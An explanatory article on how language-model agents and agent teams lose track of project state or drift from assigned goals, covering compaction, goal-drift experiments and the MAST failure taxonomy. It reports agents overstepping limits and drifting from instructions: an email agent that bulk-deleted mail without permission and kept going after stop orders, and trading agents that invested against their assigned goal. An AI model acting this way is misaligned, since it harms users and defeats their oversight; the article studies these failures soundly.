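# State desynchronization and task derailment in multi-agent language-model systems

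## What it means to lose track of the state or of the goal

State desynchronization and task derailment are two ways a team of language-model agents can fail. In state desynchronization, an agent's picture of the work no longer matches the actual state of the work, or no longer matches its fellow agents' picture. In task derailment, agents stop pursuing their assigned objective and work on something else. Either failure can leave a task unfinished, and an engineer who sees only that result can easily mistake one for the other. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which introduced the MAST failure taxonomy, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn that similar surface behaviour can have different root causes.

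### Agents and their context windows

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM that software has connected to tools, such as a file editor, a command line or an email account, and runs in a loop. The model writes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes the next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Cemri and colleagues define an agent by its prompt (its initial state), the conversation so far (its current state) and its ability to act on an environment through tools.

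The model itself keeps no memory from one step to the next. At each step, it has only what it learned in training and the text that the software supplies, which engineers call the context. The context usually holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request, the messages so far, and the file contents and command results that the agent has retrieved. The context window is the maximum length of this text.

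Long tasks can exceed the context window, and models recall details less accurately as the window fills, so agent software often shortens the context. The usual method is compaction, in which a model summarizes the conversation and the agent starts afresh from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that the model then receives only the compacted version, even if the full history is still on disk. The agent can't use anything the summary omits unless it looks it up. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes the summary as both a prediction of what the rest of the session will need and a new text, which can change what reads as settled and how cautious the agent should be. To reduce these problems, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code gives the model a warning after compaction that the summary may be out of date, along with the location of the full transcript. Many agents also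 keep notes in a file and read them later.

### How agents form a team

Developers use several agents to divide up work and to keep each agent's context short. Often one agent, the orchestrator or lead, splits the task into parts and starts other agents with a prompt for each part. In the agent teams that Anthropic documents for Claude Code, each teammate has its own context window, which starts with the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead but not the lead's conversation history. Teammates write messages to one another's mailbox files and consult a shared task list, which marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. In a simpler arrangement, sub-agents work separately and report back to the main agent. A sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand.

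A handoff occurs when one agent passes work to another by message, summary or file, and large teams make many of them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while sharing one database. Agents may not coordinate as well in other arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

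In all these arrangements, an agent depends on text that another agent chose to send or that a summary happened to preserve, both for facts about the project and for the task itself.

### Belief state, goal and goal record

A small model helps to separate the failures. Let *s* be the actual state of affairs: the contents of the files, the work done so far, what the other agents are doing. Let *b* be an agent's belief state, meaning what the agent takes to be true about those things. Let *g\** be the goal that the user or the orchestrator assigned, including its constraints, and *g* the goal that the agent's actions in fact serve. The agent's action *a* then depends on two things:

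*a* = *f*(*b*, *g*)

Neither *s* nor *g\** appears on the right-hand side, so they influence the action only to the extent that *b* and *g* track them. Even a very simple system can have a *b* and a *g*. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. A broken sensor gives it a wrong *b* and a wrong setting gives it a wrong *g*, and either fault can leave the room cold.

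Lost state means that *b* ≠ *s* while *g* = *g\**. *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this condition for human or artificial programmers working on shared code, and the notation here follows that paper. An agent begins a task at time *Ti*. A colleague changes the code at *Tj*, and the agent does not learn of it. By *Tk* the agent's belief *Bk* differs from the true state *Sk*, and work that would have succeeded in the old code may fail in the new. The same idea applies when two agents on a team hold incompatible beliefs about a file. At least one of them is wrong about *s*, though perhaps neither has any sign of it.

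In goal shift, the agent has an accurate picture of the project (*b* = *s*) but works towards something other than its assignment (*g* ≠ *g\**).

In a language-model agent, losing track of the state and losing track of the goal are not independent, because the goal is usually stored as a sentence in the agent's context. That sentence, which states what to achieve and under which constraints, is the goal record, *r*. It may be in a prompt, a message, a plan or a notes file. It passes through the same summaries and handoffs as all other information, so it can lose a word or a condition. The agent then follows its record exactly (*g* = *r*) but pursues the wrong goal, because the record no longer matches what the user asked for (*r* ≠ *g\**).

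By the plain formula this third case counts as a goal shift, since *g* ≠ *g\**. By origin it is a loss of information, because what the user asked for is a fact like any other and the agent has that fact wrong. Keeping the cases apart therefore takes one more condition, namely that a true goal shift requires an intact record:

| Case | Belief about the project | Goal record | Goal pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
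| Lost state | wrong | intact | matches the record |
| Lost goal record | right | damaged | matches the record |
| Goal shift | right | intact | departs from the record |

An agent's record of the goal can also become outdated while remaining intact. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies conversations in which the user revises the request partway through and the agent keeps working on the earlier version. In these cases *g\** has changed but the agent's version of it has not, much as a belief about a file becomes outdated when a colleague edits the file.

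### One missing export, three causes

Suppose a user asks a team of agents to add a CSV export to the reports page of a web application. The orchestrator gives the job to one agent, the coder, while a second agent is tidying the code.

An agent can lose track of the state while still working toward the right goal. For example, a coding agent asked to add an export to a reports page reads the file reports.py and starts planning. Meanwhile, a second agent renames the file to report_views.py, and the coding agent receives no message about the change. It writes a correct export function and saves it under the old name, which creates a new file that the application never loads. Although all of the code serves the request, the reports page still has no export.

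Now suppose that nobody renames anything, but the orchestrator's handoff note omits the word "CSV" and reads "add an export to the reports page". The coder builds a PDF export, tests it and marks the task as completed. The button is on the right page and works, but the user can't open the figures in a spreadsheet as they wanted.

In the goal-shift version, the note is complete and the file is where the coder expects it. The coder opens the reports page, changes the fonts, realigns the table, and picks a new colour scheme. It then finishes, leaving a page that may well look better.

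A test that checks only for a working CSV export fails in all three runs, but the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, reasoning and actions, shows how they differ. In one run, an agent writes to a path that no longer belongs to the application. In another, a note is missing a word. In the third, the note is complete, but the edits that follow have nothing to do with it.

### Why the cause matters

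The coder with the outdated file name needs the current one. Guo and colleagues divide this recovery into finding the cause of the mismatch, obtaining the missed update and revising the belief. Reminding this coder of its goal would not help, because it never lost the goal. The coder with the shortened note needs the user's original words, which a fresh file listing would not supply. The coder that restyled the page already had both kinds of information, so more information would not obviously help. It needs some other remedy, perhaps a supervisor that compares actions with the assignment, a different model or different training.

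The cases also support different conclusions about the agent. A coder that builds a PDF export from a note asking only for "an export" would very probably have built the CSV export from a more specific note, so its failure is a reason to distrust the handoff. A coder that restyles the page despite having the full note gives some reason to doubt that it will keep to other assignments, including ones where a departure would do more damage. Of the three failures, only this one suggests that the agent's aims are unstable.

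Agents also lose the record of their goal in real use. In February 2026 the AI safety researcher Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an agent with access to her email, to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in her words, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Her explanation covers how the deletions began, but it explains less well why the agent carried on after she had typed several orders to stop, as her screenshot shows. Either those messages did not reach the model in time, or it had them and continued, which would not be a case of a lost record.

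Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident as an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to", and compacted its context into a summary once it had passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletion. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted email in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the rule. In the session that the paper illustrates, the summary also misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the researchers restated the rule right after compaction, without changing the summaries, the agent deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions.

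That drop from 30 to 13 is good evidence that the missing record caused much of the misbehaviour. It doesn't explain the remaining 13, because the agents could still see the rule in those sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a weaker link in recorded coding sessions. Agents violated 7 of the 24 constraints that a summary had dropped and that later became relevant (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. Because agents also break rules that are still in their context, a record missing from the trace is a likely cause of a violation but not a proven one.

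### What the letters stand for

The b/g model uses the letters *b* and *g* to sort failures by what would have prevented them. It does not require a network to contain a separate compartment for each. Chalmers notes that "models" and "goals" serve many of the same purposes for AI systems that "beliefs" and "desires" serve for people, while avoiding some of the dispute over whether the systems have minds. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are all the b/g model needs.

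There is some evidence, from at least one small model, that losing track of the state is distinct from losing track of the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes towards a goal square. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to reconstruct the map the model was apparently using. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the reconstructed map. These look like failures of *b* with *g* intact. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves in an open maze are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes happen to be optimal on an imprecise map.

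Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model and found a kind of failure that *b* and *g* together do not cover. They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes, inferred from its choices how much it valued each position, and then measured how far each move fell short of the best move by the agent's own lights:

*R* = max over *a′* of E[*V*(*s*, *a′*)] − E[*V*(*s*, *a*)]

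Here *V*(*s*, *a*) is the inferred value of the position that move *a* leads to from state *s*, and E is the average over the states the agent considers possible. If the agent's actions followed exactly from its beliefs and values, *R* would be zero. *R* averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before the model had reasoned, and 0.268 after reasoning. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction but chose that direction anyway. The function *f* can also fail.

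An agent can have the right text in its context and still hold the wrong belief. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reserves the term "state drift" for agents that act on an outdated fact although the current one is in their context. Inspecting the network doesn't settle what the agent acted on either. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cautions that a readout of the state shows which value an observer can decode, but not whether the agent's action depended on it. In the CSV example, the coder that restyled the page may have taken up a new goal, or the request may have been in its context without guiding what it did. "Goal shift" is therefore partly a diagnosis by exclusion, made when the facts were right and the record was intact but the work departed from the request.

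## Lost state and shifting goals in single agents

A single agent can lose track of the state or drift from its goal without a teammate misleading it. Researchers have mostly studied lost state with memory tests, and shifting goals with long simulated jobs in which something draws the agent towards another objective. The main difficulty is showing that lost state caused a wrong answer in the memory tests, or that a changed goal caused a wrong purchase in the simulated jobs.

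### Outdated facts in plain view

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* defines state drift as an agent having an outdated or incomplete version of the facts even though the relevant fact is in its context. This excludes cases where the software never retrieved the fact. Better search would fix those cases, but it can't help when the fact is already in the agent's context.

To apply the definition, the researchers collected failures from existing benchmarks and had a language model judge each one using a fixed series of questions. The judge checked whether the correct fact was missing from the context, the output addressed the wrong subject, the answer was correct but in the wrong format, the agent invented an answer when it should have declined to give one, or the agent used the current value but reasoned badly from it. It labelled a failure as drift only if none of these explained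 the failure and it could show that the newer fact was still in force. A second pass then looked for another explanation for every case labelled as drift, and reclassified between 32% and 47% of them, depending on the benchmark.

The cleanest test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, in a version that puts all the relevant sessions in the prompt, so retrieval can't fail. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and judges from two model families both labelled 16 of the 36 (44.4%) as state drift. Drift was the largest category of failure, though it affected only about 5% of all questions. Of the other failures, ten were invented answers, nine had the wrong format and one came from bad reasoning.

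In one of the 16 cases, a user talks at length about a 20-gallon fish tank, mentions a 5-gallon tank, and refers once, inside a question about plants, to a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. The user later asks how many tanks there are, "including the one I set up for my friend's kid", and the model answers two instead of three. The model overlooked a tank mentioned only once. It did not rely on outdated information, since the user never gave a tank away. Drift accounted for 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combine several sessions, compared with 2 of the 8 on questions about an updated fact, so much of the measured drift may be oversight of this kind.

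The label itself is not very reliable. DeepSeek-V4 as judge called 23 of the 36 failures drift, GPT-4o called 20 of them drift, and the two gave the same verdict in 25 cases (69.4%). Judges who assigned labels at random at those rates would agree about 51.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.694 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.37

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. To handle the disagreement, the researchers counted a case as drift only when both judges did. Two people also reviewed 12 deliberately difficult cases from several benchmarks. One found drift in one case and the other in three, while the model judge had found it in six. The 44.4% is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

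The share also varies widely by task. In MemoryArena, a benchmark of multi-session tasks, state drift made up 63.5% of failures in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel planning. In travel planning, agents more often failed to address what the question asked for. These figures are less certain than the LongMemEval result because the judges all came from a single model family.

The researchers also tested whether turning on the model's reasoning would help. Accuracy on 50 questions went from 84% to 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model miscounted the fish tanks with reasoning on, though it had counted them correctly without it. The results show no sign of a large benefit, but 50 questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

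### Storing the state explicitly

Judges can disagree about why an agent failed, so the same researchers built StateMemBench, in which they know the likely errors in advance. Its 234 scenarios are long conversations about research, shopping or personal finance. Each begins as a short program of changes to facts and rules, and ordinary code replays the program to compute the correct answer. The code also computes the answers a careless reader would give, for example by trusting the most frequently mentioned value or quoting an old total without recalculating it. An agent that gives one of these answers has probably made the corresponding mistake. In some scenarios, the old answer is still correct and the careless reader wrongly discards it.

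With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly and gave the predicted wrong answer to 64.0%.

The researchers then tested StateMem, a memory system that stores each fact, rule and decision as a separate entry, linked to the entries it depends on. For example, a project might plan to hire five outside annotators because it has 1,600 items to label. If the number of items changes, StateMem marks the old number as superseded and flags the hiring plan for recalculation. With StateMem, the same model answered 36.3% of questions correctly and gave the predicted wrong answer to 49.1%. The best rival method, an ordinary search for similar passages, reached 20.5% correct. Marking old entries as superseded brought the largest single improvement, from 17.4% to 29.8%. A weaker model, Qwen-3.5-9B, gained less from StateMem, reaching 23.3%, about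 level with a rival system, and it gave the predicted wrong answer almost as often as before.

StateMem's rules closely match the mistakes planted in the benchmark, so the researchers treat its margin on that benchmark as an upper bound. On LongMemEval, which they did not design, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6% with StateMem and 66.6% with the full history.

Another, lighter method has the model write out how each relevant value has changed before it answers. On StateMemBench, this beat a control prompt of the same length by 15 to 32 percentage points. On LongMemEval, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the control did about as well. Explicit state seems to help most when values change often and depend on one another, and when the model is strong enough to use it.

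### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, carried out the first systematic test of whether agents keep to an assigned goal over a long run. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund, with standing instructions to pursue a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter it receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it can look up emissions, buy and sell. Polluting companies have forecasts of around 8 to 11% a quarter and clean ones mostly below 2%, so no stock offers both high growth and low emissions.

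The researchers then add pressure towards the other goal. News articles describe rival funds that prospered after dropping their environmental rules. A pension fund writes that it can't keep sacrificing retirees' benefits. Colleagues send unrelated technical questions as a distraction, and once the agent has begun to drift, further articles praise the new direction. No message instructs the agent to change its goal.

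To score drift, the researchers calculate the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal. They call this share *φb* in a baseline run without pressure and *φe* in the test run:

*GD*actions = *φb* − *φe*, or 0 if *φe* is the larger

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Comparing with the baseline keeps general incompetence from counting as drift, but factual mistakes that occur only in the test run still count.

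All four models, from 2024, drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore the competing goal.

In a harder version, the researchers kept this firm wording but told the agent to maximize profit until the fund held $5 billion, then to minimize emissions and sell its polluting stocks. They also added a score for inaction, based on the polluting stocks that the agent failed to sell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, and it drifted only slightly through inaction. The other three models drifted substantially, and GPT-4o mini did so after as few as 16 quarters. All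 four models tended to do worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

Arike and colleagues tested why a long phase of profit-seeking made drift worse. When they replaced that phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier output. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. The evidence fits a later finding by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models mostly resist such pressure but often adopt the drift in a weaker agent's transcript.

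The instructions stayed in the context in all these runs, so the goal record was intact. But to pass the two-phase test, the agent also has to look up the fund's value and notice that it has passed $5 billion. An agent that missed the threshold would keep buying profitable stocks, believing it was still following its instructions, and the formula would count this lost state as goal drift.

Some agents had clearly noticed it. In one transcript, the agent looks up the fund's value, $5.33 billion, and writes that it is in the emissions phase. It then splits its $21.3 million budget equally between two solar companies and two oil companies, citing "stakeholder concerns". It knew the phase and had its instructions, but still allocated half the money to the competing goal. The agent also mistakenly tried to buy oil stocks that weren't on offer that quarter, so those purchases failed. The mistake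 doesn't affect the score, because unspent money and money spent on oil both count as budget not invested in the assigned goal.

### Does drift level off?

Drift in the two-phase test grew with the length of the profit-seeking phase, which might suggest that it grows without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level, which they call a context equilibrium. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that has the original goal and the same conversation. At each turn *t*, both models assign probabilities to possible continuations *y*. If *q* is the tested model's distribution and *p* is the reference model's, the divergence between them is

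*Dt* = Σ *qt*(*y*) log [*qt*(*y*) / *pt*(*y*)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Dongre and colleagues model how it changes from one turn to the next:

*Dt+1* = *Dt* + *gt*(*Dt*) + *ηt* − *δt*

Here *g* is the systematic tendency of the divergence to rise or fall from its current level, *η* is random variation, and *δ* is the effect of an intervention such as a reminder of the goal. The equilibrium *D\** is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fit a straight line to the observed changes:

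*Dt+1* − *Dt* = *a* + *bDt* + noise, which gives *D\** = −*a*/*b*

For the open model Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, *a* = 29.202 and *b* = −1.432, so the equilibrium is about 20.4. If the divergence is now 18, the expected change, ignoring noise, is 29.202 − 1.432 × 18 = 3.4, so the next value is about 21.4. The following step brings it down to about 19.9. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + *b* = −0.432, so the values alternate above and below 20.4 as they approach it.

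These numbers come from conversations of only eight turns, in which the model repeatedly rewrites a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user asks for an increasingly conversational style. The divergence did not keep growing over those turns, but the fitted line is weak evidence that a force pulls it back. If the divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. The slopes without reminders were −0.957, −1.049 and −1.432. Part of the measured divergence is also not drift, since Llama and GPT-4.1 would phrase things differently even if both followed the goal perfectly.

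The fitted effect of reminders is also mixed. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. With reminders, the 8B model's slope was −2.444, which multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −1.444 at each step, so the fitted process, taken literally, overshoots the equilibrium by more each time.

A second experiment gives better support for reminders. Three open models played customers with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard, in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. When the researchers restated the aim at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6 to 12%. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and aim, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

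The models playing customers had their goal in their setup from the start, so the reminders gave them no new information and presumably worked by making the goal more prominent. Restating the rule also helped in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, but most of the summaries in that experiment had lost the rule. Because a reminder can help whether the goal is missing from the record or present but neglected, its success does not show which problem caused the failure.

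### When the goal record is missing or out of date

Compaction loses some parts of a goal more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions dropped 6.2% of the requirements for features, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its half-finished files what it is building, but the files don't show what the user told it not to touch, so after compaction it may build the right thing in a way the user had ruled out.

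Wang and colleagues measured heavier losses when they inserted standing instructions into contexts that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long. The summaries retained 17% of the instructions on average. Retention rose above 90% when a separate program extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary. Keeping a plan outside the model may have a similar benefit. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, plan abandonment rose from 0 to 100% when Arjmandi (2026) removed the external plan store, though in only a few runs of one game.

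In other cases the record survives, but the user has since changed the goal. *When Users Change Their Minds* introduces this problem as "intent drift" and tests it with a benchmark called IntentFlux. The benchmark starts from tasks with an automatic grader, such as programming problems and database queries. A simulated user then adds, replaces and withdraws requirements until the request matches the original task, so the original grader still applies. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

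Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when the request came in a single message, but 18% to 26% after the dialogues with the most changes. Dialogue length explains little of this drop. Qwen3.5-122B had a mean score of 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in long dialogues without changes, and 0.469 in equally long dialogues with changes.

An agent that follows a user's old request may be failing at its goal or at its knowledge of the state. The agent works toward the wrong goal, as it would if it had lost its record of the goal, but the cause may be missing information. *When Users Change Their Minds* treats intent drift as a state-maintenance problem.

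In another comparison with Qwen3.5-122B, adding the exact final request to the end of the dialogue raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.549. This recovered 44% of the 0.411-point gap between the dialogue and single-message scores, so some of the loss was a state failure about the goal. The other 56% remained even though the agent had the correct request in its context.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found a larger recovery. When the user switched between database tasks, GPT-5.5 answered 65% correctly, compared with 75% when every turn restated the full current request and 80% with a single message. Tack and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 state the user's current intent after each turn of a conversation about mathematics. It was right 96% of the time after two changes of detail but only 82% after two switches to a different task. Its final answers after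 two switches were correct 87% of the time, so it can rarely have known the new goal and pursued the old one anyway.

The remaining 56% in IntentFlux is not good evidence of goal shift either, because plans and partial results based on the old request stay in the conversation and can mislead an agent that knows the new one. The researchers also found in the traces that agents often dropped requirements the user had withdrawn. In tasks that called software functions, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong field, which means the agent had registered the change but carried it out incorrectly.

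Neither paper divides the failures in quite this way, but under the definitions used here, following a superseded request is a state failure about the goal unless there is evidence that the agent knew the current one. That evidence can be hard to get, as a stock-trading test by Menon and colleagues shows. After 15 steps, they replaced the instruction to maximize profit with one to minimize emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. The goal record was up to date, and only the agent's earlier messages and trades still reflected the old goal. The researchers could not tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit had failed to notice the new instruction or had disregarded it.

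Asking the agent for its goal just before it trades would help. If it answers "profit", it has the wrong belief about its goal. If it answers "low emissions" and then buys oil stocks, it is departing from a goal it can state. But the question can also remind the agent of its goal. In one run by Arike and colleagues, GPT-4o stated its goal when asked and then identified polluting stocks that it should already have sold. It is therefore safer to ask the question in a copy of the run and let the original continue without it.

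## What the MAST taxonomy counts and how it maps onto state and goal

A team of agents can lose track of the state or drift from its goal in all the ways a single agent can, and it can also fail because of what its members do or don't tell one another. The best-known catalogue of such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025. It defines 14 failure modes and includes counts of how often each occurred in a large set of traces.

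The modes describe behaviour that an annotator can see in a trace, such as repeating a step or stopping too early. Lost state and goal shift are causes of behaviour, so some modes cannot be assigned to just one of them. Under the earlier definitions of belief state and goal record, about 8% of the recorded failures look like lost or unshared information, and about 9% look like leaving the task or the role. About 60% could be either, and the rest concern how agents check and finish their work.

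### How the researchers built MAST

Cemri and colleagues built the MAST taxonomy from observed failures rather than a list of expected ones. Six experts read 150 traces, noted what went wrong and grouped similar problems. Annotators then labelled traces independently, compared their labels and rewrote the definitions that had caused disagreement, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. To count failures at scale, the researchers used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.77.

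The model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time. Each trace receives 14 labels, one for each mode, so at a 6% error rate the average trace would have 14 × 0.06 = 0.84 wrong labels. Errors on this scale would have little effect on the counts of common modes, but a few wrong labels could double the count of a rare one.

Naming the main cause of a failure seems to be harder than marking every problem present. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators sorted 536 runs into four categories derived from MAST. Their agreement on the primary category was only 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators. A fourth annotator then reviewed the labels, and the final categories differed from the three annotators' combined labels in 21% of the runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which also assigned one primary MAST mode to each failed run, reports a better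 result, with 87.5% exact agreement. Deciding between lost state and goal shift requires a judgement about the main cause, so the lower figures from *Repair or Resample?* are the more relevant reason for caution.

MAST's percentages are shares of all recorded failures, and one trace can contribute several. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of these failures, but the share of runs that contain it can be much higher. In one set of 100 runs, 97 contained a repetition. Annotators can also record a failure in a run that succeeds, and for some traces nobody can check the outcome. *MASIF* (2026) reused the MAST traces and kept 1,048, after removing those that had no verifiable correct outcome or that it could not reproduce.

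The percentages also changed between versions of the paper. Version 3, which the table uses, attributes 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% to task verification. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) still quotes an earlier split of roughly 42%, 37% and 21% in a synthesis of 27 papers. Cemri and colleagues did not sort their failure modes by state and goal, so the table's last column is an interpretation based on the definitions used here.

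| Mode | What happens in the trace | Share | State or goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | The work breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% | Undecidable |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent oversteps its role, perhaps acting as another agent | 1.5% | Leaving the role |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo completed steps | 15.7% | Undecidable |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and reverts to an earlier point | 2.8% | Lost information |
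| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognize when to stop | 12.4% | Undecidable |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason | 2.2% | Lost information |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% | Undecidable |
| 2.3 Task derailment | Agents depart from the objective of the task | 7.4% | Leaving the task |
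| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not share something that others need | 0.85% | Unshared information |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% | Lost information |
| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its stated reasoning | 13.2% | Undecidable |
| 3.1 Premature termination | Agents stop before they have met the objective | 6.2% | Verification |
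| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% | Verification |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Agents check the work but reach the wrong verdict | 9.1% | Verification |

### Lost or unshared information

In four modes, which together account for 7.75% of recorded failures, an agent lacks information it should have had. The clearest example is loss of conversation history, where the agent's context no longer contains recent messages, so its belief state reverts to an earlier point in the work. If the missing messages included an instruction, the agent has also lost part of its goal record.

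A conversation reset usually has the same effect, since the restarted dialogue omits the progress made so far. Its classification is less certain because an agent might also start again with the whole history in its context. No information would then be missing, and the question would be why the agent ignored the history.

In information withholding, one agent does not share information that a second agent needs, so the second agent acts on an incomplete picture. The label does not indicate why the first agent did not share it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this mode as "state desynchronization", in which agents reach different interpretations of the same target. That description treats a cause and its result as the same thing. Withholding can desynchronize a team, but so can a file that changes without anyone's knowledge, and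 two agents can interpret the same complete message differently.

Ignored input fits the group least well. The message arrives, but the agent acts as though it had not, much like a single agent that overlooks a fact in its own context. But an agent may also read another agent's suggestion, judge it to be wrong and carry on. To tell these cases apart, an annotator would have to find out whether the agent considered the suggestion, and the trace may not show this.

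MAST has no mode for an agent that works from an outdated copy of shared files. In the earlier example, the coder saves a correct CSV export under the old file name just after a colleague has changed it. No agent withheld information it was asked for, the conversation is complete, and the coder kept to its task. An annotator might record only that nobody tested the finished page. The 7.75% therefore leaves out a central kind of state desynchronization, except where its effects match another label.

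Other failures also fall outside MAST. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported on GitHub into 65 types, and 63% of the episodes belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. When the researchers inspected 50 episodes individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them (78%). They also found that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, which is what it was designed for.

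### Leaving the task or the role

Task derailment (7.4%) and disobeying the role specification (1.5%) are the modes that most resemble goal shift. A derailed team works on something other than its objective. An agent that disobeys its role specification departs from the part of the goal record that describes its job, for example when a reviewer rewrites the code it was supposed to comment on.

Even these labels establish only that the work departed from the assignment. A true goal shift also requires that the agent still had the assignment, and MAST's annotators did not have to check this before choosing derailment. A newer set of traces shows why this check matters. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent was built on OpenAI's Codex software and ran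 with one of three models. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it lost conversation history in 24% of runs. As the runs grew longer, it forgot the alerts it was meant to investigate and drifted into other work.

An annotator would record that sequence as both lost history and derailment. Restoring the forgotten alert might well prevent the derailment, so by cause it belongs with the lost goal records. With another model, Kimi-K2, about a quarter of failed runs derailed differently: after a tool returned a minor error, the agent abandoned the incident to debug its own investigation scripts. Kimi-K2 lost history in only 7% of runs, so a missing record is a less likely explanation for most of these cases. They are better candidates for goal shift, although an agent might have believed it needed working scripts to solve the incident.

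### Modes that could be either

Five modes, which account for 59.9% of recorded failures, could each result from lost state, a lost goal record or a changed goal. Disobeying the task specification (11.8%) is the clearest example. An annotator who compares the result with the user's request could mark this mode in all three versions of the CSV example.

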